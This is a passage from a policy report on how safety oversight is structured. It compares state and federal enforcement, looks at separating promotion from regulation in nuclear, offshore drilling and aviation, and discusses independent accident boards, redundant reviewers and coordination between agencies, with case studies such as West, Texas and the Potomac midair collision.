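Bradbury (2006), in *Regulatory Federalism and Workplace Safety*, also found fewer workplace deaths from 1981 to 1995 in states with their own programs, after adjusting for differences between states. His data came from death certificates, which miss some workplace deaths. Morantz used a more complete count, so the agreement between the two studies is somewhat reassuring. But they compare largely the same groups of states over partly overlapping years, and any hidden difference between those groups could bias both results.

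### Pollution that flows to the next state

A state's inspectors may protect its own residents well but neglect people across the border. Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, tested this with measurements of water quality in American rivers from 1973 to 1995. Under the Clean Water Act, a state can replace the EPA in issuing pollution permits to factories and sewage plants. If states are more lenient when the pollution flows elsewhere, water should get worse downstream of states that issue their own permits.

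Sigman found that water quality was about 4 percent lower downstream of these states, which cost people there about $17 million a year. The effect is modest but in the direction economic theory predicts. It suggests that a federal auditor should look hardest at sites whose pollution crosses a state line, because the state's own voters are unlikely to complain about them.

### What the states' choice hides

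Each state decides whether to run its own safety program, and its reasons may also affect safety. For example, if the states with the most capable safety departments were the keenest to run their own programs, they would probably have had fewer deaths even under federal inspectors. A simple comparison would credit the state programs with the whole difference. Ideally, researchers would avoid this bias by assigning state programs at random.

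Morantz looked for signs of this problem by interviewing state officials, none of whom said that unusually dangerous workplaces had led their state to set up a program. She also points out that states could hardly have chosen on that basis, because detailed state injury data did not exist in the 1970s. The same lack of data makes it impossible to check whether the gaps in injuries and deaths predate the programs.

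She adds that a state's motives may not matter. If a state took over enforcement to go easy on business, any extra injuries would still result from the law that let it do so. This is a good answer for judging the 1970 law as a whole, but it is less useful to a legislature deciding whether to offer a program to more states, because the next state to join may differ from those that volunteered early.

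Comparing each state with itself, before and after a switch between state and federal enforcement, would remove the effect of many permanent differences between states. Few such comparisons are possible in workplace safety, because almost no state has switched since the 1970s. California's governor moved to end the state's program in 1987, but funding returned within two years. After a 1991 fire killed 25 workers at a North Carolina chicken plant, federal inspectors enforced the rules alongside state inspectors until the state had corrected its program.

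The river study has an advantage here because states took over permits in different years, so Sigman could compare the same monitoring stations over time. This removes fixed differences such as geography. The comparison could still mislead if a state took over permits just as its industry was growing, because the growth would pollute the river regardless of who issued the permits.

The statistical evidence therefore gives no good reason to avoid state-run programs in general. If anything, it slightly favors them on workplace deaths. But it comes from accidents common enough to compare statistically, and a program with a good average record can still miss the rare failure that causes a disaster.

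### Early signs of failure

An auditor could look for these signs before anyone is hurt:

- **Old problems remain open.** Sort the unfinished corrective actions by age and find out what the overseer has done about the oldest.
- **Consecutive audits contain the same finding.** After the second one, the federal agency should stop asking for another plan and impose a penalty or send its own inspectors.
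- **Inspectors cannot arrive unannounced.** Ask for the date of the last surprise visit, and go along on the next one.
- **The overseer has never stopped anything.** Check whether it has the legal power to shut down equipment, and whether its staff know how to use that power.
- **The overseer depends on the operator.** Find out who pays its staff, who can dismiss them, and how many have other jobs.
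- **The operator knows about defects that the overseer does not.** Compare the operator's internal defect list with the overseer's files.
- **Records do not match the equipment.** Choose a few items at random and have someone examine them. At San Bruno, the records described a welded pipe as seamless.
- **Old equipment is exempt from tests that new equipment must pass.** List the exemptions in both state and federal rules, and ask when anyone last reviewed them.
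- **A fake application succeeds.** Test federal offices as well as state ones, and include the sellers who are supposed to check licenses.
- **Reported injuries fall while deaths do not.** Compare injury reports with hospital or insurance records to see whether employers are hiding accidents.

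## Separating promotion, regulation and accident investigation

If Congress tells a federal agency both to help an industry grow and to keep it safe, the agency can have a conflict of interest much like that of Washington's old subway committee.

An agency that sells drilling rights knows how much money it brings in each month, but not how many explosions its inspectors prevent. If a safety test delays a well by three weeks, the company complains, the revenue arrives late, and a member of Congress may call the agency's director. If the director waives the test, most likely nothing goes wrong. Over the years, staff learn which decisions get them into trouble, so an agency can drift toward weak regulation without any corruption.

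Combining promotion and regulation also has advantages. Carrigan and Poole (2015) note that mixed missions can leave a regulator's staff unsure of their goals, but also let the agency share information and avoid duplicated work. The people who know most about a new reactor are often the ones developing it. Congress still mixes such roles. The Commerce Department, for example, promotes American business and houses the federal office that tests advanced AI models.

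### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. Two years later, a group of utilities wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie in Michigan. The AEC's safety advisers had doubts about it. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC withheld their report from Michigan's governor and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. The AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the agency then issued a "conditional" construction permit. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966.

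The AEC also had too few regulators. Between 1965 and 1970 their number grew by about 50 percent while their licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, according to an NRC history. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Utilities complained about the delays, and critics of nuclear power complained that the rules were too lax. By 1974 supporters and critics agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate the technology, according to the NRC's *Our History*. Fu and Phillips-Robins connect the separation to reactor accidents in 1961 and 1966, but the growing caseload and the loss of public trust probably mattered more, because the accidents happened long before Congress acted.

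In October 1974, President Ford signed the law splitting the AEC. The NRC took over regulation, and a new research agency took over development and weapons. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle 2025) describes how both the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

The split didn't quickly produce a better regulator. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. The NRC did not make sure other plants learned from this. In March 1979 much the same sequence melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had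 inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. The NRC became much more demanding about operator training and emergency planning after the accident. Its independence may have made that easier, but there is no way to know how an undivided AEC would have responded.

### The offshore drilling regulator

The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated the safety of drilling. On April 20, 2010, a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped.

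President Obama's commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors. It also found that the demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had often pushed the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to put development ahead of safety. Under several administrations, MMS had tried to require companies to adopt a documented system for managing safety. The industry objected, and MMS did not adopt the requirement until September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS also dropped a plan to collect more data on incidents after the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost, so companies had no legal duty to report near misses. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies underreported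 injuries.

By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided MMS into three bodies, for revenue, leasing and safety. The oil spill commission had wanted stronger protection for the safety body, with a director serving a fixed term of five or six years and a budget that came directly from industry fees. It had also wanted a statute to make the change permanent, but Congress never passed one.

### Whether the separations helped

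The best statistical evidence comes from *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a study of 144 federal agencies. It used scores that the White House budget office under President George W. Bush gave to government programs, based on how well they met their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 points, and the rest averaged 56.9. After adjustment for each agency's budget and political leaning, the gap was about 9.5 points. The scores have a visible bias, since agencies with more conservative leanings did better. They also measure progress toward official targets, which an agency can meet for years before a disaster.

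Carrigan nevertheless doubts that revenue collection made MMS a weak safety regulator. The revenue staff worked largely apart from the offshore staff, in different offices with different skills and computer systems. Congress mostly criticized MMS for collecting revenue poorly, which would be surprising if the agency had been neglecting safety to bring in money. Leasing and safety staff did work closely together, so a conflict between those two roles is more plausible. But Carrigan attributes much of the agency's leniency to presidents, Congress and a public that wanted more drilling from the mid-1990s on. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure, though it would have had no leasing targets to meet.

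The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to remedy an earlier separation. Two Interior bureaus had shared offshore leasing and regulation, and at various times they duplicated some tasks and overlooked others. Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* concludes that competing missions are usually most harmful when they conflict with a program's own targets. Checking for that conflict is more useful than asking whether an agency has more than one mission.

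The new safety bureau took years to become competent. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) reports that the bureau still investigated incidents under pre-spill procedures and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. The bureau had also reversed a post-spill reform by making its environmental staff report to regional managers again. It carried out GAO's recommendations between 2016 and 2021, and GAO eventually found that it had met all the criteria for the restructuring, according to the 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*.

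A more modest benefit of the split seems well supported. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, says in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) that it put a safety official in the regular meetings of Interior's leaders. Before that, offshore safety had mostly come up after an incident. He thinks a combined agency could give safety the same attention if its managers wanted to.

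On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the department's leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration, leaving revenue separate. In the department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, he argues that having two bureaus duplicated executives, computer systems and support staff, and that the stricter rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. He also attributes the 2010 disaster to failures by companies rather than to the structure of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Company failures were the immediate causes, but his account omits the oil spill commission's findings about the regulator.

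The shrinking workforce has added to people's worries about the merger. The two bureaus together had about 1,500 employees under President Biden and about 1,000 in early 2026, and the administration proposed cutting that to 874 while expanding oil leasing and starting a seabed mining program. Senior Democrats asked the GAO to investigate two days before Burgum signed the order (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Burgum had told Congress in May that he wanted "more inspectors" and fewer support staff. One secretary created the separation by order and another ended it the same way, whereas the AEC split has lasted for half a century partly because undoing it would take an act of Congress.

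### Investigators who cannot give orders

An accident investigator needs to be independent of the regulator as well as the industry, because the regulator may have helped cause the accident. In the Metrorail and San Bruno cases, the NTSB blamed federal agencies along with the operators. It could hardly have done so as freely if the department that those agencies belong to had controlled its budget.

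When the NTSB began work in 1967, it was part of the new Department of Transportation and depended on the department for money and administrative support. Congress made the board fully independent in a 1974 law, reasoning that investigators might have to criticize the department's rules and officials. The board's five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By statute, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025, President Trump removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, without giving a public reason, and Brown sued.

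With about 400 employees, the NTSB can't keep an expert on every aircraft, locomotive and pipeline, so it invites companies, unions and agencies with useful technical knowledge to join an investigation as "parties." An airplane's manufacturer might send engineers to help examine damaged components under the direction of an NTSB investigator. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers. They can propose findings, but they do not write the analysis or vote on the probable cause.

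A manufacturer that takes part in an investigation may steer investigators away from its own mistakes. RAND researchers who studied the party system for the NTSB warned in 2000 that parties facing large lawsuits had a conflict of interest, and recommended that the board draw more on outside experts. Including parties with opposing interests helps, since a pilots' union has reason to challenge an airline that blames the pilots. The NTSB can also punish a party, as it did in June 2024 when it cut off Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown out of an airliner in flight, because the company had discussed the investigation with reporters.

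The NTSB's recommendations are not binding, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any. Regulators, companies and others have adopted roughly four-fifths of the more than 15,000 recommendations the board has made. This high rate includes alternatives that the board accepted in place of what it had asked for, and it does not show the long delays before some recommendations were adopted. After a 1969 collision in Connecticut, the NTSB began urging railroads to install systems that stop a train automatically when its engineer makes a mistake. Congress required them on many lines in 2008, and railroads finished installing them in 2020.

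An accident investigation board that could issue orders would have to weigh their cost and defend them in court, and it would eventually have to investigate accidents that happened under rules it had written. Without that power, the board can recommend what it thinks would prevent the next accident, even if the regulator considers the measure too expensive.

Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, but investigators' factual reports remain admissible. NTSB staff can testify about what they observed but not about their opinions of the cause. An injured passenger can therefore use measurements of a broken part but must hire an expert to explain why it broke. This is meant to keep the investigation from becoming a trial, so that a company's engineers can speak more openly. The protection is limited, because a damaging fact can hurt a company in court almost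 as much as a damaging conclusion.

### The Chemical Safety Board

In 1990 Congress created a similar body for chemical accidents, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which began operating in 1998. Like the NTSB, it has five seats and cannot issue fines or orders, and the law limits the use of its conclusions in damages suits. It relies more on its own staff and on subpoenas, and does not use the NTSB's party system. The EPA and OSHA must respond to its recommendations within 180 days but can refuse them. In 2006 the board asked OSHA for a standard on combustible dust in factories. Two years later, a sugar dust explosion in Georgia killed 14 workers. OSHA started writing a standard but later abandoned it.

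The Chemical Safety Board has roughly a tenth of the NTSB's staff and budget and is far less well known. From 2020 until early 2022 it had only one member, and unfinished investigations piled up. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed abolishing it, but Congress kept funding it. The second Trump administration again requested no operating money in its budget for fiscal year 2026 and planned to close the board by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicated work that the EPA and OSHA could do. Congress again funded it.

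Both agencies do investigate chemical accidents, as the administration says, but they mostly look for violations of their own rules, and an accident can happen at a plant that broke none of them. A board that costs about $14 million a year would pay for itself by preventing one large explosion every few decades. It is still easy to cut, because few members of Congress have voters who depend on it. Anyone proposing an accident board for AI should consider how it would survive the first attempt to cut its funding.

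### Letting Boeing check Boeing

Separating promotion from regulation does not help much if the regulator relies on the companies it regulates for information. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida, Congress largely removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission. But the agency still let manufacturers' employees examine designs and sign approvals on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in this program, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

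The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which could push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving part of the tail. The version Boeing first described to the FAA worked only at high speed and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. A single faulty sensor could then trigger it repeatedly.

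Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not. Boeing asked those officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed, believing it would operate only in rare conditions. The FAA had at first kept the authority to approve MCAS but later delegated it to Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by House investigators, 39 percent of the responding employees who did delegated work for the FAA said they perceived potential "undue pressure" on their work.

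In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 people. The FAA made that decision itself, knowing the estimate, so delegation doesn't fully explain the second crash.

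Three weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020 it changed direction:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a large manufacturer chooses to act on its behalf, and must provide advisers for them.
- Anyone at the company who interferes with those employees' work for the FAA exposes it to civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can take over a safety-critical function without a pilot's command.
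- The FAA may not delegate approval of a novel critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

Congress allowed delegation to continue. The FAA's acting head had testified in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The 2020 law focuses the agency on what is new, which is sensible because a regulator can safely delegate routine checks of familiar parts. The FAA still depends on the company to say what has changed. It has also adjusted how much it delegates in response to Boeing's conduct. It took back the final safety sign-off on each new 737 MAX in 2019 and began sharing that task with Boeing again in September 2025.

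### Nuclear licensing since 2025

Complaints that the NRC is slow and overcautious have led both parties to revise the 1974 arrangement. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, told the NRC to adopt a mission statement that commits it to regulating efficiently and not unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, which gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and tells it to rewrite its regulations and reconsider its radiation standards. An earlier order requires independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit significant rules for White House review. In June 2025 the president fired one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

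A companion order allowed the Energy Department, instead of the NRC, to approve test reactors built outside the department's national laboratories, and set a goal of having at least three running by July 4, 2026. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects. The department therefore selects the projects, promotes the technology, works toward a political deadline and judges whether the reactors are safe, which is close to the combination of roles that Congress ended in 1974. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety requirements for these projects and shared them with the companies before making them public.

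The 1974 law requires an NRC license for some of the department's demonstration reactors, including those meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. The administration treats the pilot reactors as research. Since the developers plan to sell these designs, opponents can reasonably argue that the reactors are commercial demonstrations and need a license.

Supporters answer that a regulator with no responsibility for energy supply is also biased, because it takes the blame for an accident but not for the delay when a safe reactor opens ten years late and a coal plant keeps running in the meantime. They add that the Energy Department has decades of experience overseeing its own reactors, and that small test units contain far less radioactive material than a commercial plant. These are good arguments for letting the department approve experiments at remote sites.

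They are weaker as arguments for the commercial licensing that follows. Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has tested, and not to revisit risks those departments have already addressed. A promoting department's judgment about a small experiment could then be applied to a fleet of commercial reactors near cities. The NRC would need the power to reopen any earlier finding that depended on the test reactor's size, location or short life.

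The NRC has also shown that it can move faster while still doing its own review. In December 2025 it finished its safety evaluation of a reactor that TerraPower plans in Wyoming, about a year and a half after accepting the application and well ahead of its original schedule. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* concludes that the recent reforms are producing real gains in efficiency, but warns that careless further changes could damage the NRC's independence and public confidence. Its recommendations include lower licensing fees, simpler environmental reviews and more NRC staff. These would shorten the wait for a license while leaving the decision with an agency that has no role in promoting reactors.

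## Overlaps and gaps between agencies

The average U.S. law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to a 2016 count by Farhang and Yaver cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Two agencies may then do the same job, or each may assume that the other is dealing with a hazard. Anyone designing an oversight system needs to know how much a second or third reviewer improves safety and what can cancel that benefit.

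### When every reviewer must approve

Suppose a reviewer misses 20 percent of dangerous products and wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe ones. A legislature that finds this too risky requires approval from three such reviewers, who work independently. The chance that all three miss a dangerous product is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. But a safe product also needs all three approvals, and the chance that it gets them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the reviewers together block 27.1 percent of safe products.

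Whether this is a good trade depends on the product. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications are for dangerous products. A single reviewer would approve 10 dangerous products and block 95 safe ones. Three reviewers would approve fewer than one dangerous product on average, but would block about 257 safe ones. The two extra reviewers are worth having if approving a dangerous product does at least 17 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, which is probably the case for reactors but probably not for toasters.

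The figure of 0.8 percent also depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, which is optimistic if they all read the same company's test results. Suppose a tenth of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects all three. Then all three miss 2 percent of dangerous products for that shared reason, and each misses another 18 percent for separate reasons. The joint miss rate is about 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18, or 2.6 percent, more than three times the earlier figure. A fourth reviewer would only reduce it to 2.1 percent, and no number of reviewers could get it below 2 percent. It would be better to spend the money on giving one reviewer its own source of data.

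Engineers call these common-mode failures. *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures* (Apostolakis, 1975) studied them as part of a project on nuclear power. They are easy to underestimate because nobody can list every cause that two reviewers might share. *When failure is an option* (Downer, 2009) argues that ambiguities in regulators' reasoning about redundancy, including in aviation, make their predictions unreliable. If a second agency had reviewed the 737 MAX using Boeing's early description of MCAS, it would have missed the later changes, as key FAA engineers did.

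### When any one approval is enough

If the developer instead needs only one approval and may apply to each reviewer in turn, a dangerous product stays off the market only if all three reviewers catch it, so 48.8 percent of dangerous products get through. Each extra reviewer raises that share, and a fourth would bring it to 59 percent.

| Rule | Dangerous products approved | Safe products blocked |
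|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one approval is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% |

A developer usually has some idea of which reviewer is the most lenient. If three reviewers miss 10, 20 and 40 percent of dangerous products, the developer will choose the last one, and the other two's care will make no difference. Reviewers may also become more lenient if they depend on fees from the companies they review. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator that had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the lenders it supervised. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010.

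Requiring approval from two of three reviewers reduces both mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections compared with a single reviewer. Separate agencies seldom vote this way because each applies its own statute, but the rule could work for a panel of technical reviewers. The reviewers must be independent of one another, and the developer must not be able to choose them.

### Agencies that relax because others are watching

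The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with a flight he had taken on which something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, which Landau called "a very redundant system." Landau complained that government reformers treated such redundancy as waste and wanted agencies whose parts fitted together exactly. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. The same blog's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) uses his argument to criticize the Pentagon's budgeting system, which looks for duplicate weapons projects in order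 to eliminate them.

Landau said little about the harm of blocking things that should go ahead. Heimann (1993) addressed it in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, a study of how NASA organized its decisions before and after it lost a space shuttle in 1986. NASA could fail by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one. Requiring several units to agree to a launch makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, while letting any one unit approve a launch does the opposite. Advice to add redundancy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which error to prevent.

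Both arguments treat a reviewer's error rate as fixed, but people work differently when they know someone else is checking. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modeled mathematically how agencies decide how much effort to put into a shared task. If either of two agencies can do the job and both want it done, each has a reason to leave it to the other, so two agencies can do worse than one. In Ting's model, duplication is most useful to legislators when no agency shares their goals, and it may be unnecessary when one does.

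Sagan (2004) raised a similar worry about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Each guard may pay less attention because there are others, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Each new guard might also help a thief. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of 100 has almost a 10 percent chance of including at least one guard who would.

When several reviewers check the same product, relying on each other's work is a bigger danger than carelessness. If all three reviewers in the earlier example become careless enough to miss 40 percent of dangerous products, their joint miss rate rises from 0.8 to 6.4 percent, which is still far below the 20 percent that one careful reviewer misses. Each would have to miss more than 58 percent before the single reviewer did better. These figures assume that the three work independently. If two of them simply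 accept the conclusions of a third who misses 40 percent, the joint miss rate is 40 percent, twice that of the single careful reviewer.

Ting's result comes from a model and Sagan's argument relies on examples, so neither shows how often real agencies relax in this way. Someone designing an oversight system can still guard against it with little effort by requiring each reviewer to record its findings before seeing anyone else's.

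### The explosion in West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at a fertilizer company's warehouse in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes after the first report, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people.

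The company had stored the fertilizer in wooden bins inside a wooden building. At least seven public bodies had some responsibility for the site or its chemicals, but none had made the company store it differently.

| Body | What it oversaw | Why it did not control the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA | Worker safety | Its explosives standard covered ammonium nitrate but allowed wooden bins; it had last inspected the site in 1985 |
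| EPA | Accident plans for listed chemicals | The company had a plan for its ammonia tanks; ammonium nitrate was not on the list |
| PHMSA | Transport of hazardous materials | It fined the company in 2012 over ammonia transport, but had no authority over the warehouse |
| Department of Homeland Security | Chemicals that terrorists might steal | The company never reported its stock to the department |
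| Texas state chemist | Fertilizer quality and the security of ammonium nitrate | It had no authority over fire safety |
| Texas health department | Yearly lists of stored chemicals | The company reported up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, but the department only collected the lists |
| Local government | Land use and fire codes | The county had no fire code, nor did the state; homes, schools and a nursing home stood nearby |

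Several of these agencies monitored the company, but they focused mostly on its ammonia, a toxic substance stored in separate tanks. An inspector could check the company's ammonia plan, find it in order and leave without considering the ammonium nitrate. The law divided oversight of the site by type of chemical and type of harm, which left no agency responsible for the risk of fire in the fertilizer warehouse.

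The Synergist's *CSB* (2016) reports that the board called the rules for storing this fertilizer a "patchwork" and found that neither the EPA's nor OSHA's regulations dealt with it adequately. The board's chairman had already blamed federal, state and local regulators in 2014 for failing to identify and correct a serious hazard, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Deadly Texas fertilizer plant explosion blamed on regulatory failures* (2014). In 2016 a federal law enforcement agency said that someone had set the fire deliberately, which others have disputed. However the fire started, the fertilizer would have been much less likely to explode in a building that could not burn.

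The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the EPA to require risk plans for large stores of ammonium nitrate fertilizer and asked OSHA to treat it as a highly hazardous chemical, according to IEN's *West Report OK'd, Stricter Ammonium Nitrate Standards Urged*. A year after the final report, all 19 of the board's recommendations were still open, according to its web page *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire* (2016). Texas had already acted on part of the problem in 2015, when it gave fire marshals the power to inspect fertilizer warehouses and required companies to keep combustible materials at least 30 feet from the fertilizer. Moving the warehouses away from homes would be much harder. The board found that 83 percent of the 40 Texas facilities storing the fertilizer were within a quarter mile of a home, the Texas Tribune (2016) reported.

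### The collision over the Potomac

In West, nobody with the power to control the hazard had recognized it, but many people had known for years about the hazard near Washington's Reagan National Airport.

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River at an altitude of about 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was on Route 4, which the FAA had drawn along the river for helicopters, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The airliner was descending across that route to land on runway 33. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that a helicopter flying at 200 feet along the eastern shore would have had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airplane on a normal approach, and even less if it flew farther out over the river.

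The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists the FAA's failures first among the causes. The agency had placed the helicopter route too close to the approach path, had no evidence that it had done the required yearly reviews, and had not acted on warnings. It also relied too much on "visual separation," in which a pilot promises to see and avoid another aircraft. The helicopter crew made that promise twice but probably never identified the right airplane among the lights. In the tower, one controller handled both helicopters and airplanes, although enough staff were present to split the job.

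The Army's main failure was not making sure that pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be, which led the crew to fly above the route's limit. The Army also had no program for analyzing flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know that they routinely flew too high there. The brigade's safety manager said nobody had filed a report of a near collision in the area. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only about half his time on flight safety.

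There was plenty of data on close encounters between helicopters and airplanes. Homendy reports that helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 came within 500 feet of airplanes 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025. From 2021 to 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. An FAA system for flagging risky encounters produced 874 reports for the area over about three years. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the reports as a near midair collision.

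Much of this information never reached the people who could have used it. When a helicopter came too close to an airliner, the airliner's collision-avoidance system could warn its own pilots, but pilots of helicopters without such a system got no warning. The FAA had no process for telling those helicopters' operators afterward. One operator changed its procedures once it learned that its helicopters had been triggering these warnings. The Army did not take part in the main program for sharing aviation safety data and did not ask the FAA for such data.

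After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years and also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used such markings only for hazards on the ground. Members of the group recalled getting little explanation of why the route wasn't changed.

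Each safeguard depended on another that was weaker than it seemed. Controllers relied on pilots to keep their distance. Several Army pilots believed that staying below the published altitude would keep them clear of airplanes, but the FAA had not designed the route to do that. This resembles Sagan's worry about guards, except that the pilots and controllers misunderstood what someone else's safeguard did rather than being lazy.

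The division between the FAA and the Army contributed to the accident but was not its main cause. The FAA had the data, the controllers' warnings and the authority to move the route without the Army's permission. About six weeks after the accident, it removed the dangerous section from the chart. The division made matters worse because the Army, which had the strongest reason to complain about the route, did not know enough to do so. Congress had put one agency in charge of the airspace in 1958, but that alone did not make the military and civilian sides share information.

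The NTSB made 50 recommendations (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). Among other things, it asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It asked the Army to start monitoring flight data.

On December 7, 2026, congressional leaders announced a compromise bill, the ROTOR Act. The Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC* (2026) reports that it would require military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace to carry equipment that helps pilots locate nearby aircraft, except on high-security missions. Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026) gives the deadline as 2031 and reports that the bill also provides for reviews of helicopter routes. Both chambers still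 had to vote. The deal needed the agreement of four committees, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) notes, because Congress also divides responsibility for civil and military aviation.

### Four ways to coordinate

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) recommend responding to such failures in most cases by improving coordination between agencies rather than merging them. They describe tools that range from informal agreements to binding rules. They argue that mergers are rarely politically feasible and often just turn a dispute between two agencies into a dispute between two divisions of one agency. A merger can also remove a useful second check.

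**A lead agency** manages a decision that several agencies share. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by long delays in approving power lines across federal land, told the Energy Department to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but it had little effect, and applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies signed a new agreement that gave the lead on federal land projects to the departments that managed most of the land, and added deadlines and a single shared record. The first attempt suggests that a lead agency fails when it cannot make the others keep to a timetable. It may also fail if it considers only its own part of the problem.

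**Mandatory consultation** requires one agency to hear from another before it decides. The weakest versions let the deciding agency ignore the advice. Stronger ones require it to respond publicly. When the EPA writes pesticide rules, for example, it must publish any comments the Agriculture Department sends within 30 days, along with its own response. The rule for hydropower licenses is stronger still, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with the law. The strongest versions require the other agency to agree, which gives it a veto and brings back the problem of the 27.1 percent.

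Consultation works well when one agency lacks information that another has. It fails when the deciding agency treats it as a formality, or when the law leaves out the people who know about the hazard. The FAA's procedure for handling hazards at individual airports involved the agency's own managers and unions, but did not require the FAA to include the airlines or the Army.

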